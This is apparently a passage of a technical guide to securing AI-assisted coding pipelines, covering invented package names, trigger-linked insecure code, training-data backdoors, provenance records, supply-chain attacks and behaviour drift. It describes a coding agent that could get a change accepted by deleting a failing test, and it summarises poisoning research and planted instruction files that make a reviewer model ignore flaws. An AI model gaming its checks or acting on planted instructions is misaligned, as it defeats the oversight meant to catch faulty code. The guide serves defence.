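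In April, Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put Spracklen and colleagues' questions to five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. Each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages it referred to, so the best 2026 model in the test did no better than the best 2024 model. The comparison is rough, because Spracklen and colleagues mostly asked the models to list the packages they needed, while Churilov read install commands and import statements. Earlier versions of the paper also counted some correct imports as inventions, because a Python package and the module inside it can have different names. Fixing this and other errors lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

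Small models invent packages much more often. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), eight models, some of them very small, invented 24.7% of their Python packages on average. Giving the models looked-up information (retrieval) reduced this to 11.5%.

An agent can look up packages itself, but it doesn't always do so. Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode, another coding agent, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Opus declared an out-of-date version of a package in 29% of valid runs and DeepSeek in 39%. Both did well where a package manager could fetch the current version. GitHub Actions has no command for this, and there both agents wrote an old version from memory in all 30 runs. For example, they chose version 4 of the action that fetches a repository's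 code when the latest was 7.0.1. An old version is not necessarily vulnerable, but it may lack security fixes.

Agents invent the names of repositories and skills (sets of instructions for an agent) as well as packages. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) found that when agents were asked to copy a repository or install a skill, they produced nonexistent names in up to 100% of cases, depending on the name and the model.

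### Cases outside the laboratory

The best-documented case began in October 2025, when someone added 47 model-written skills to a GitHub repository. At least two contained an instruction to run react-codeshift, a package that did not exist. Its name blends those of two real packages, jscodeshift and react-codemod. By January 2026 the instruction had spread to 237 repositories, mostly through direct copies, according to Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*. Eriksen, who works for Aikido, registered an empty package under the name before an attacker could. After an initial burst of downloads from automated scanners, the package kept getting one to four a day. He attributes these to agents following the skills, which is plausible, although download counts do not identify who is downloading.

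People also spread package names that models invent. In *What is Slopsquatting?*, Durnas describes how the researcher Bar Lanyado uploaded an empty package called huggingface-cli after models kept recommending it. The package received more than 30,000 downloads in three months, and Alibaba had copied the install command into one of its public repositories.

Evidence of criminal use is weaker. Koi Security's *PhantomRaven npm malware hidden in invisible dependencies* describes 126 malicious npm packages with over 86,000 downloads, and says that their author chose names that models invent. One was unused-imports, which resembles the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. But ESLint, a tool for checking JavaScript, also lets developers drop the eslint-plugin- prefix in its traditional configuration format, so a person could easily make the same mistake. Durnas concedes that nobody can prove what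 the attackers intended with such names. Koi Security says the packages were stealing credentials, but Endor Labs' *Return of PhantomRaven* reports that no secrets appear to have been taken. Endor Labs softened its account after an exchange with the packages' author and after the data-harvesting code was removed.

Churilov found that people had registered 25 of 2,282 package names invented by models within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 other packages that had already hosted malware, which the registries had removed. Churilov had accidentally published the list of names that all five models invented. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the study was small and could only have detected a rise from about 1% to at least 10.5%.

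Attackers do sometimes register these names, but none of these cases includes a documented theft from someone who installed a package because a model suggested it. The checks are still worth having because they take little effort.

### Insecure code and hidden triggers

A registry lookup can expose an invented package, but generated code can run without errors and still be insecure. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports tests of DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks, each run five times under each of 121 versions of its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. With no additions to the prompt, 19% of the responses contained vulnerable code. The figure was 27.2% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, although the location was irrelevant to the tasks.

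CrowdStrike describes this as a relative increase of almost 50%, which is about eight percentage points in absolute terms. Each version of the prompt produced only 250 responses, and with 121 versions, a few differences of that size could arise by chance. Mentions of Falun Gong and Uyghurs also led to significantly less secure code, and this pattern is more convincing than the single result.

In a follow-up test, a longer request about Uyghurs produced a working web application with a sign-up form and an administration panel. The application had no real authentication, so anyone could open the panel. CrowdStrike repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time. A similar request for a football fan club's website produced milder flaws.

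To create a backdoor, someone deliberately arranges a model's training so that a trigger they choose produces behaviour they choose. A model can also learn an association that nobody intended. CrowdStrike could not establish why certain words affected DeepSeek-R1's code, but considers it unlikely that the model was deliberately trained to write insecure code. The company suggests that training the model to follow the Chinese government's political line may have led it to associate those words with negative traits, which then affected its code.

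Planting a deliberate trigger may be easier than researchers had assumed. They had thought an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested this by training 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. Training on 250 such documents was enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after the trigger, but 100 were too few. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

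Producing gibberish is a much simpler behaviour than writing subtly insecure code, and the researchers did not test whether more complex behaviours need more documents or whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger that switched the model's language from English to German weakened as training continued on clean text. The study shows that a small number of documents can be enough to plant a trigger, but it does not show that anyone has planted one in a coding model.

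A team can look for accidental associations by running its usual tasks with and without the company's name, country and industry in the prompt. A deliberate trigger is harder to find because it could be any string, and testing a similar one may reveal nothing. The poisoned models in the language experiment behaved normally when they saw phrases similar to the trigger. Checks on the code itself work regardless of the cause, so an open administration panel fails the same test whether an attacker, a political association or an ordinary mistake produced it.

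### Checks for each kind of output

Each of the following checks should be ordinary software that the model's proposed change cannot alter. Otherwise, the model could get a change accepted by deleting the test it fails.

A project can turn a fixed list of labels, like the one suggested for the Codex labeler, into a schema, a machine-readable definition of valid output. Valid output can still be wrong, such as a "low risk" label on a dangerous change. It helps to include a value such as "needs a person", so that the model doesn't have to guess, and to avoid passing any free-text explanation to scripts.

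**Packages.** Sharma and colleagues' software, also called YUL, intercepts an agent's change to a list of dependencies before it is written to disk. It looks up each package, blocks any that are missing or out of date, and returns a correction to the agent. When the agent first wrote an old version, it ended up with the latest one in 93% of runs with Opus and 96% with DeepSeek. *PackMonitor* (2026) checks package names even earlier, while the model is generating them.

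Checking that a package exists is a weak test because a slopsquatted package does exist. An approved list is stronger because a new package must wait until a person has checked who publishes it and why the project needs it. The list should also specify where each package must come from. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026) found that coding agents are far better at catching bad names than bad sources, and install from untrusted registries almost unconditionally. In an older version of this problem, described in *Slopsquatting meets dependency confusion* (2025), a researcher named Birsan found companies' internal package names in leaked files and registered them publicly with high version numbers, and his code ran when the companies' systems installed it. The PhantomRaven packages downloaded their harmful code from a web address during installation, and npm's site showed them as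 having no dependencies. A rule against dependencies from web addresses would have blocked them.

An approved package can still receive a malicious update, as Cline's did. An age rule partly addresses this risk by blocking any version published in the last few days, which gives other people time to find the problem. Cline's malicious release was the current version for about eight hours, so a one-day rule would have blocked it. But some malicious packages stay available much longer. Endor Labs found 88 more PhantomRaven packages, published between November 2025 and February 2026, and 81 were still on npm when it wrote about them.

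An age rule also delays security fixes and conflicts with YUL, which requires the latest release. A reasonable compromise is to require the newest version that has passed the waiting period, and let a person approve an urgent fix sooner.

Static analysis examines code without running it and looks for known dangerous patterns, such as a password written into the source or user input pasted into a database query. It is much worse at detecting that something necessary is missing. A scanner may find nothing wrong with CrowdStrike's open administration panel because it can't determine that the page was meant to be private. A test that requests the page without logging in would reveal the problem immediately. But tests only cover what somebody thought to check, and if the same model writes the code and the tests, the same mistake can affect both.

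**Infrastructure.** Many teams describe their servers, networks and permissions in files. A tool such as Terraform compares these files with what is already running and produces a plan listing everything it would create, change or delete. A policy check then compares the plan with fixed rules. One rule might forbid databases that accept connections from the public internet, and another might require a person's approval before anything deletes a production database. The plan should be checked as well as the edited file, because a one-line edit can make the tool delete a database and create a new one. The check misses harmful changes that no rule covers and values that aren't known until the plan is applied. The system can also change after the check, so the pipeline should apply the exact plan it checked and stop if that plan is out of date.

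In a staged release, a new version first receives a small share of the traffic. Monitoring software checks for errors and delays, then either expands the release or returns to the old version. This limits the harm from faults that appear only under real use. It does little about a leak that causes no errors or a fault whose trigger hasn't occurred yet. Returning to the old version also does not restore deleted data.

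### One change with five faults

Suppose an online shop asks an agent to let customers download their invoices as spreadsheets. The agent adds a package, writes the download page and edits the deployment file, which sets how the service runs on the shop's servers. Its proposed change contains five faults.

| Fault | What stops it | Why other checks miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The spreadsheet package has an invented name, which a stranger registered two days ago | Approved list; a three-day age rule would also work | The package exists, so a registry lookup succeeds |
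| Customers can download one another's invoices | A test that requests another customer's invoice | Static analysis finds no dangerous pattern |
| The service has almost full control of the machine it runs on | Policy check on the deployment settings | The page works normally, so its tests pass |
| The memory limit is too low for large invoices | Staged release, when the service starts crashing | The limit is within policy, and the tests use small invoices |
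| The service writes customers' addresses to its log | Possibly a reviewer | No rule or test covers the log, and nothing crashes |

Packages must be checked against the approved list first, because the job that runs the tests also installs the dependencies. If the check happened only at the merge, or later during a staged release, code from an unapproved package would already have run on the test machine.

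The agent may also have to rate the risk of its own change. A rating of "low risk" passes schema validation even if it is wrong, so the pipeline must not use the rating to decide whether to skip the other checks.

### A second model as reviewer

A careful reviewer might notice the addresses in the log, and projects increasingly use another model as the reviewer. This helps less if the two models make the same mistakes. If the author model introduces a fault with probability P(A), and the reviewer then misses it with probability P(M | A), the fault gets through with probability P(A) × P(M | A).

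Suppose the author puts a fault in 5% of changes and the reviewer misses 10% of faults in general. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the author's habits, 0.5% of changes contain a fault the reviewer misses. If the reviewer misses half of the faults this author tends to make, the figure is 2.5%, five times as high.

Such overlap can be large. In Churilov's data, all five models had 104 invented names in common. These were under 5% of the distinct invented names but 42% of all uses of invented names (2,699 of 6,363). Choosing a reviewer from another company does not reliably avoid the problem. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini shared 34% of their combined invented names, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same company, shared 18%. Churilov suggests that different companies' models learn the same wrong names from the same public texts, or extend the same naming habits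 too far.

Newer models also share errors. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both specified outdated versions of GitHub's actions in every run. If either reviewed the other's workflow file without looking up current versions, it would probably not flag version 4 as outdated.

However, these results concern what models write, and a model may recognise an error that it would also make. When Spracklen and colleagues asked four models whether particular Python packages were real, three identified their own inventions with over 75% accuracy. The fourth, CodeLlama, called most names valid. In 2026, *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* similarly found that models that installed a malicious package without comment detected the problem when asked. A reviewer should therefore be asked to review the change as a whole and to answer specific questions, such as whether each new page checks who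 is logged in.

Models can also judge short pieces of code fairly well. CrowdStrike used one to score all its responses and had a person score 85 of them for comparison. On that sample, the model identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy (95% Wilson interval about 83% to 95%). A team can test its own reviewer by planting faults that the model that writes its code has made before and counting how many the reviewer finds. The reviewer may do worse under attack, because an outsider can plant an instruction file that makes it ignore a flaw it normally finds.

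Ordinary programs should handle every check they can settle, such as whether a package is on the approved list. The second model is most useful for faults that no rule describes. It can block a change or flag it for human review, but a change it approves should still go through every other check.

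## Recording which model, prompt and tools produced an output

A change can pass every check and still turn out to be faulty months later. By then the runner is gone, someone may have edited the issue that led to the change, and the provider may have retired the model. Maintainers can trace the fault to its origin only if the pipeline recorded the model, prompt and tools when it generated the change.

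### What to save from each run

Suppose the date picker in a small JavaScript library shows the wrong month, and a maintainer asks an agent to fix it. The table below is an invented record of that run. The hashes, shortened here, are strings computed from a file's contents, so changing even one character of the file changes its hash.

| Field | Saved value |
|---|---|
| Triggering account | `mira-k`, a maintainer, who added the label "agent-fix" at 09:14 on 3 November |
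| Model snapshot | Requested `example-coder-2026-09-14`; the response named the same snapshot |
| Provider endpoint | The provider's European address, through the company's gateway |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0, at most 8,000 tokens of output |
| System prompt | `fix-bug.md`, hash `a07c…`, full text saved |
| Configuration files | `AGENTS.md` from the main branch, hash `19d2…`, full text saved |
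| Untrusted inputs | Raw title and body of issue 214, by `visitor88`, as fetched at 09:14, hash `c5f0…` |
| Tool calls and results | Read three files, edited `calendar.js`, ran the tests (41 passed); full log saved |
| Harness version | Version 3.2.1, container hash `77ab…`, one plugin at commit `e30d…` |
| Output | A patch, hash `f218…`, full text saved |
| Approver | `tomas-b` approved patch `f218…` at 11:02 and merged it as commit `8c44…` |

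The harness, not the model, should write this record and store it where the agent can't change it. The record should include the full text of the prompt as well as its hash, because a hash can confirm that a saved prompt is unaltered but can't be used to recover a lost one.

A model snapshot is a fixed, dated version of a model. Many providers offer a general name that they can switch to a newer version, so a record containing only that name doesn't identify which version was used. The record should also include both the model named in the request and the model named in the response, because they can differ, for example when Anthropic's safety filter redirects a request.

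Prompts can also change on the way to the model. LiteLLM's open-source gateway passes requests from a company's software to many model services. Between 4 and 10 July 2026, two versions of the gateway moved system messages to another part of the request when customers ran Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock. The answers were still correct, but customers who reported the problem were spending two to three times as much per day. A log kept by Claude Code would have shown the system messages in their original place, so a team that uses a gateway should log each request as it leaves the gateway.

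The same applies to tools that run on someone else's server. Red Hat (2026) points out that whoever runs such a server can change what it returns without a commit, a review or a test run in the customer's repository. Only the saved response shows what the agent read, because the address in a configuration file just identifies the server the agent called.

### Why a rerun can't replace the saved output

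A record of the model, prompt and settings usually isn't enough to reproduce an output, even at a temperature of zero, so it is useful to keep the output too. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token (a word or part of a word), and at zero the model always picks the most probable one.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers when asked about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

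A server can give different answers to the same request because it processes requests from several users together in a batch. The fastest way to divide up the additions depends on the size of the batch, which varies with the other users' requests. Thinking Machines found that a server that receives exactly the same set of requests gives exactly the same answers. This rules out the usual explanation, which is that graphics processors run many calculations at once and finish them in an unpredictable order.

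The order of addition matters because computers store these numbers with limited precision:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

The differences inside a model are normally far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks. The model then generates every later token from different preceding text.

The researchers fixed this by rewriting three operations (normalisation, matrix multiplication and attention) so that each adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it.

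A team that runs its own model can accept that tradeoff, although a change of hardware or software may still alter the results. A customer of a hosted model can't choose how the provider's server adds numbers. In the Feynman test, a rerun would have reproduced even the most common answer less than 8% of the time. A rerun has fewer chances to differ on a one-word label than on a long patch, but both outputs take little space to store. An agent's rerun also depends on its tools, and a web page or issue may have changed since the original run.

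### Who signs a provenance record

The record of the agent's run ends with a merged commit. A provenance record then covers the steps from that commit to the published package. Its usual format comes from in-toto, an open framework for signed statements about the steps in making software. An in-toto statement has a subject (the name and hash of a file) and a predicate (whatever the signer asserts about that file). SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) defines a predicate for builds that identifies the builder, the source repository and the build parameters.

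A team can define its own predicate for an agent's run, with the patch as the subject and the fields in the table above as the assertion. The merged commit then links the record of that run to the package's provenance. Without the record of the run, the package's provenance goes back only as far as commit `8c44…`.

When a workflow publishes to npm with provenance, the job presents its workflow identity token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that identifies the workflow, and the job, rather than a maintainer, uses it to sign the provenance record.

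A consumer's software can then check the signature and certificate, compute the hash of the downloaded package and compare it with the hash in the record. These checks show that the record is genuine and belongs to this package. The consumer still has to compare the builder, repository, workflow and branch with the expected ones, because an attacker's own repository can also produce a valid record. A missing record can also be a warning, as with Cline's unauthorised release, which had none.

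SLSA (2026) grades builds by level and places npm's records at Build Level 2, which requires a hosted build service and authenticated provenance. This stops an impostor who registers a similar package but can't produce a record from the real repository. Level 3 also requires isolating builds so that they can't affect one another or reach the signing credentials.

### Malicious releases with valid records

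In the May 2026 attack on TanStack, attackers published 84 malicious package versions, all with valid provenance. They opened a pull request from a fork, and a badly configured workflow ran its code with the main repository's privileges. That code poisoned a cache that the release job later restored. Once inside that job, it took the workflow identity token from the runner's memory and published directly to npm. According to Tenable's *CVE-2026-45321*, the attackers never modified the publishing workflow.

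The records were accurate. They named the correct repository, the correct workflow and the main branch, so a consumer who checked all three against the expected values would still have accepted the packages. Several reports described the records as Level 3. The SLSA project disputes this, arguing that a build service that met Level 3 would have prevented the cache poisoning. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but its argument is sound, since Level 3 explicitly forbids one build from planting entries in a cache that another build uses.

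In the attack on Red Hat's npm packages on 1 June, someone used a maintainer's compromised account to push a counterfeit release workflow to short-lived branches, according to BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*. The workflow requested identity tokens and published packages with valid provenance, without touching the protected main branch. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research group, counted at least 32 affected packages with a combined 80,000 or so downloads a week, and reports that the attacker bypassed code review.

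Different checks would have helped in the two cases:

| Check | TanStack | Red Hat |
|---|---|---|
| Record has a valid signature | Passes | Passes |
| Record has the expected repository | Passes | Passes |
| Record has the main branch | Passes | Should fail |
| Someone reviewed the source commit | Passes | Should fail |
| Builder isolates each build | Would have blocked the cache attack | No help |
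| An independent rebuild gives the same package | Should fail | Probably passes |

SLSA now has a separate Source Track for evidence about commits, such as whether branch protection was on and who reviewed the change. A policy requiring this evidence would address attacks like the one on Red Hat.

In an independent rebuild, someone else builds the package from the same source on separate machines and compares the results. TanStack's source was clean, so a clean rebuild would have differed from the malicious package. In the Red Hat case, a rebuild from the attacker's commit would probably have reproduced the malware. The comparison requires a build that gives the same result each time, which is a good reason to commit a model's output before the build rather than call the model during it.

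The CyberSec Guru reports that an attacker abused the publishing workflow of another npm package, openapi-react-query-codegen, and that the malicious releases carried valid provenance.

Even a perfect build record omits the instructions that led to the code. If a maintainer had merged and released the weakened security check from the GitInject tests, the package's provenance would have been valid and accurate, with or without an isolated builder. Only a record of Claude's review would show the planted instruction, so that record needs separate fields for configuration files and untrusted inputs.

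### When a supplier is compromised

A pipeline that uses a model also depends on gateways, plugins, tools and sometimes downloaded model weights. An attacker who controls one of these doesn't need to inject a prompt.

LiteLLM suffered two attacks in 2026. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of its package to PyPI. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* explains that the attackers got the maintainer's PyPI credentials through an earlier compromise of Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its pipeline. The malware collected cloud keys, SSH keys and database passwords.

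LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the packages were live for about 40 minutes, while Snyk says about three hours. Snyk's figure of 3.4 million downloads a day averages out to about 94,000 downloads in 40 minutes. The OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary, says the attack reached more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines.

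LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image was safe because its build pinned dependencies to exact versions. The attackers had also bypassed LiteLLM's release pipeline. The company responded with a more isolated pipeline and began signing its Docker images so customers could check where an image came from.

In October, attackers used LiteLLM's new pipeline to release a malicious version, 1.107.0. LiteLLM says the pipeline "built, signed and published" it, so a customer who checked only the signature would have had no reason to reject it. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a master key that someone committed to a public repository in May, which led to the theft of three GitHub tokens.

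*LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers used stolen tokens both to push the release and to approve it. The approver field in a record identifies an account, so one attacker with the right tokens can appear to be two people. An approval that requires a fresh login with a physical security key would be harder to fake.

Neely (2026), in *The plumbing is now the target (LiteLLM)*, writes that the attackers pointed the official pipeline at a lookalike repository. He relies on LiteLLM's first account of the attack, parts of which the company later corrected. If this detail is right, a provenance record naming the source repository could have exposed the switch, but a signature alone could not have.

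Pinning would also have protected many customers in October. The Korean summary *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026) lists the affected Docker tags, which included `latest` and `main-stable`. The publisher can move a tag to another image, so anyone who fetched one of these during the attack got the malware. A customer who had pinned the hash of an earlier image would have kept getting that image.

### Plugin4Shell and pins that nobody checked

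A pin helps only if the software verifies it. Coding agents install plugins from marketplaces, which review a plugin and then pin it to one commit. *Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR in September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned commit but never checked that they had received it.

*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) describes the main method. Git, the version control system, identifies each commit by a hash but lets people give a branch almost any name, including one that looks like a hash. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could use the pinned commit's hash as a branch name and put different code on that branch. Git would then check out the branch instead of the commit, and the agent would report that it had installed the pinned version. Gemini CLI fetched the right commit, but a different naming trick could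 then make it switch to the wrong code.

The fix is a one-line check, run after fetching the code, that stops the process if the commit actually present isn't the pinned one. Constantin reported on 21 September that Anthropic had fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI in Codex 0.146.0. Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan to fix Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product.

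AIR sells a plugin marketplace that it says was unaffected, and its warning of "millions of agents" refers to agents that were exposed, not attacked. The attacker must also control the plugin's repository. For the main method, the repository must be on a host that allows branch names resembling hashes, which AIR says effectively rules out GitHub. The exposure is therefore narrower than the headline suggests, but an affected team that audited its configuration would have seen a correct pin even though the harness had loaded the wrong code. A run record should contain the commit or hash of the plugin that the harness loaded, computed from the files on disk.

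Model weights need the same check. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. Someone who downloads the model can verify the signature and confirm that the files match the list. This detects a file that an attacker replaced after signing, but not a backdoor already in the weights when the publisher signed them. It also doesn't help customers of a hosted model, who never receive the weights and have to trust the provider's statement of which model answered.

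### Marking code that a model wrote

Run records are detailed but stored separately from the code, so projects also mark AI-written changes in the repository. The simplest mark is a commit trailer, a line at the end of the commit message that credits an agent as co-author. Claude Code adds one by default. Projects can also give each agent its own account, so that its work appears under a separate name.

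Agent Trace, an open format proposed by the company behind the Cursor editor, can record the origin of individual lines of code. For each range of lines, it can store whether a person or a model wrote them, which model it was and a link to the conversation. Style-based detection uses a classifier to look for patterns that are more common in models' code than in people's, so the code doesn't need to be marked.

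| Method | How someone can forge it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| Commit trailer | Type the line by hand | Someone edits the message or combines several commits |
| Separate agent account | Steal the agent's token, or set a false author name in git | A developer copies the code into their own commit |
| Agent Trace | Edit the file, unless somebody signed it | Code moves or changes without an update to the trace |
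| Style-based detection | Imitate the style | Reformatting, editing or a newer model |

The separate account is the hardest to forge, provided that people check which account pushed the change and not the author's name in the commit, which can be set to anything. Even so, the account doesn't prove where a change came from. In RyotaK's attack, an outsider obtained a token for the Claude GitHub App, and anything pushed with it would have appeared to come from Claude.

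Agent Trace gives the most useful detail for a file that a person and a model wrote together, but it depends on every editing tool keeping the record up to date. Style-based detection can work on code from people who don't cooperate, but it gives only a probability and can't link a line to a particular prompt or run. A project should not accuse a contributor on that basis.

With all four methods, a missing mark doesn't show that a person wrote the code. If a project reviews AI-written changes more strictly, contributors have a reason to remove the mark. It is safer to apply the same checks to every change and use the marks to find the relevant run record.

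### What full logs can expose

A complete log contains everything the model read, which may include private code, customer details and credentials. In March 2026, LiteLLM disclosed that some of its customers' logs could contain API keys in plain text. This could happen when a customer's own safety check returned the whole request, including its headers, and LiteLLM logged the result. The keys could then appear in spending logs and monitoring data that more people could read.

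Stolen logs can also give attackers access to other systems. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* reports that LiteLLM initially believed the October attackers had found developers' GitHub tokens in the logs of an internal deployment exposed to the internet. This early account may be one of the parts the company later corrected, but a log containing live tokens would be a valuable target in any case.

The harness should therefore remove credentials before it writes the log. Filters that look for known formats will miss some credentials, just as GitHub's secret scanner missed the slightly altered key in Microsoft's lab test. Keeping secrets away from the model is more reliable, because a secret the model never receives can't end up in its log.

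Keeping only hashes of the text would protect privacy but make most investigations impossible. Short values such as email addresses may still be exposed, since anyone can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches. A keyed hash, which requires a secret to compute, prevents this. A reasonable compromise is to encrypt the full text, let only a few people read it and delete it after a fixed period, while keeping the hashes, versions and account names for longer. The right period depends on how long a release stays in use and on what privacy law allows.

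Logged issues and web pages still contain any instructions an attacker put in them, so an agent that reads the logs needs the same restrictions as the agent that read the original text.

Sigstore's public log is permanent and open to everyone, so a team that signs its run records there should publish only a keyed hash of each record and keep the record itself private.

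## Detecting changes in a model's behaviour over time

Maintainers have to compare records from many runs to detect behavioural drift, where a model starts to handle similar work differently. For example, a reviewing model that used to catch missing login checks might start to miss them, even though the repository has not changed and every request still succeeds. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) warns that alarms on error rates miss silent changes, and estimates that teams take between a day and several weeks to notice one.

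The public debate began in 2023, when Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared dated versions of ChatGPT's models and reported that the newer ones did much worse on some tasks, including writing code that ran without editing. Critics objected that the study had mistaken a change of format for a loss of ability, because its test failed code that the newer versions had wrapped in formatting marks. A difference between versions does not by itself show that anything got worse, but even a change of format can break a pipeline script that expects bare code.

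### Four sources of change

The most obvious source of change is a new model version. The provider may point a general name at a newer snapshot, or the team may choose one itself. Requesting a dated snapshot prevents the first, but it does not fix the system that serves the model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) reports on 69,600 responses to the same prompt, collected from six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026. OpenAI attached a code to each response to identify the system configuration behind it. One dated snapshot of GPT-4o returned 37 different codes, the fewest of any name, and a dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 returned 163. OpenAI has not published exactly what the code depends on and has since marked it as deprecated. The variation in codes does not show that the answers changed.

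The second source is a serving fault. The provider still runs the intended model, but a software or hardware error corrupts the results, often for only some requests.

The third cause of a change in behaviour is an edit to the prompt or harness. Maintainers know about their own edits, but many harnesses update themselves. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, a coding agent's harness, on 50 bug-fixing tasks with the same model throughout. Later releases showed no statistically significant increase in bugs fixed, but they used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. Every regression described in the paper had passed the project's automated checks. According to the paper, users who notice such a decline usually blame the model. The paper also found that five popular harnesses averaged between 1.5 and 18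 releases a week.

Finally, the mix of inputs can change while the component stays the same. If a library becomes popular with beginners, its triage bot will apply the label "question" more often, although it would still label any given issue the same way. A related problem is concept drift, which *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026) defines as a change in the relationship between inputs and the correct outcomes. For example, maintainers may decide to count a missing translation as a bug. The bot's previous label for such an issue is then wrong, even though neither the bot nor the issue has changed.

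### Combining canaries with production measures

A canary set is a collection of fixed test inputs that a team runs repeatedly. For a triage bot, it could contain 50 old issues with labels the maintainers agreed on. For a reviewer, it could contain code changes with planted flaws, such as the weakened token comparison in the GitInject tests, along with sound changes that the reviewer should pass. *PRISM* (2026) describes a system for customer-service chatbots that reruns its whole test suite every day to detect a change within 24 hours.

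A canary set's inputs stay the same, so a change in its results can't be due to a change in the mix of inputs. To distinguish changes in the model from changes in the harness, the team can run the set both through the whole pipeline and directly against the provider's interface with a saved copy of the full prompt. The team also needs measures from real work, such as the share of outputs that the checks flag, the share that maintainers reject, output length and the number of tool calls. It should also measure characteristics of the inputs, such as length, language and type of issue.

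| Source of change | Canaries through the pipeline | Canaries sent directly to the model | Real work |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Results change | Results change | Outputs change from one date onwards |
| Serving fault | Some results change | Some results change | Outputs change for some requests, perhaps on one platform |
| Edited prompt or harness | Results change | No change | Outputs change after the edit or update |
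| Different mix of inputs | No change | No change | Inputs and outputs both change |

These patterns suggest a cause but do not prove it. For example, a serving fault that affects every request produces the same pattern as a new model version. Running the canaries through a second cloud platform that offers the same model can help distinguish the two, since a fault may affect only one platform. The patterns in the table also do not reveal concept drift, because the outputs stay the same while maintainers reject more of them.

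### Comparing two samples of answers

A model's answers vary from run to run, so one different answer is weak evidence that the model has changed. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) treats detecting a change as a two-sample test. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from a reference and from the service under test, then checks whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. The reference can be the same service at an earlier date or a copy of an open model that the tester runs.

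Their statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. Let k(y, y′) be the number of positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. Then

MMD = (average k within the old sample) + (average k within the new sample) − 2 × (average k between the samples).

If the old model always answers "bug" and the new one always answers "fix", the averages are 3, 3 and 0, so the MMD is 3 + 3 − 0 = 6. If both always answer "bug", the MMD is 3 + 3 − 6 = 0. Real samples give a value above or below zero even when nothing has changed. To judge a result, the tester can pool all the answers, then repeatedly split them at random into two groups and recalculate the MMD. The p-value is the share of these splits that give an MMD at least as large as the original MMD.

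The test needs only text. In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, it had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included watermarking and quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save money. It was much less likely to detect the mildest form of quantization. The test detected nearly every swap of one model for another, but only about 75% of swaps between certain closely related Llama models.

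Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, at less than $1 per test. Eleven services gave answers that differed from those of Meta's released weights. Some of these differences were larger than if the service had used a different model. Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the nine providers, whose services all passed, but the paper states that no provider saw the results before publication.

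A large MMD does not necessarily mean worse answers. On a coding test, differences in MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in differences in accuracy. The statistic also compares characters position by position, so one extra word at the start of an answer can make everything after it look different.

### Tracking token probabilities

Before a model picks a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some providers return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These numbers hold much more information than the chosen token, because they can shift a lot without changing which token is chosen.

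Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send a prompt consisting of the letter "x" and ask for one token in reply. They repeat this several times in each period and average each token's log probability, which removes much of the ordinary variation between runs. The statistic is the average absolute difference between the two periods:

S = (1/n) Σ |āᵢ(old) − āᵢ(new)|,

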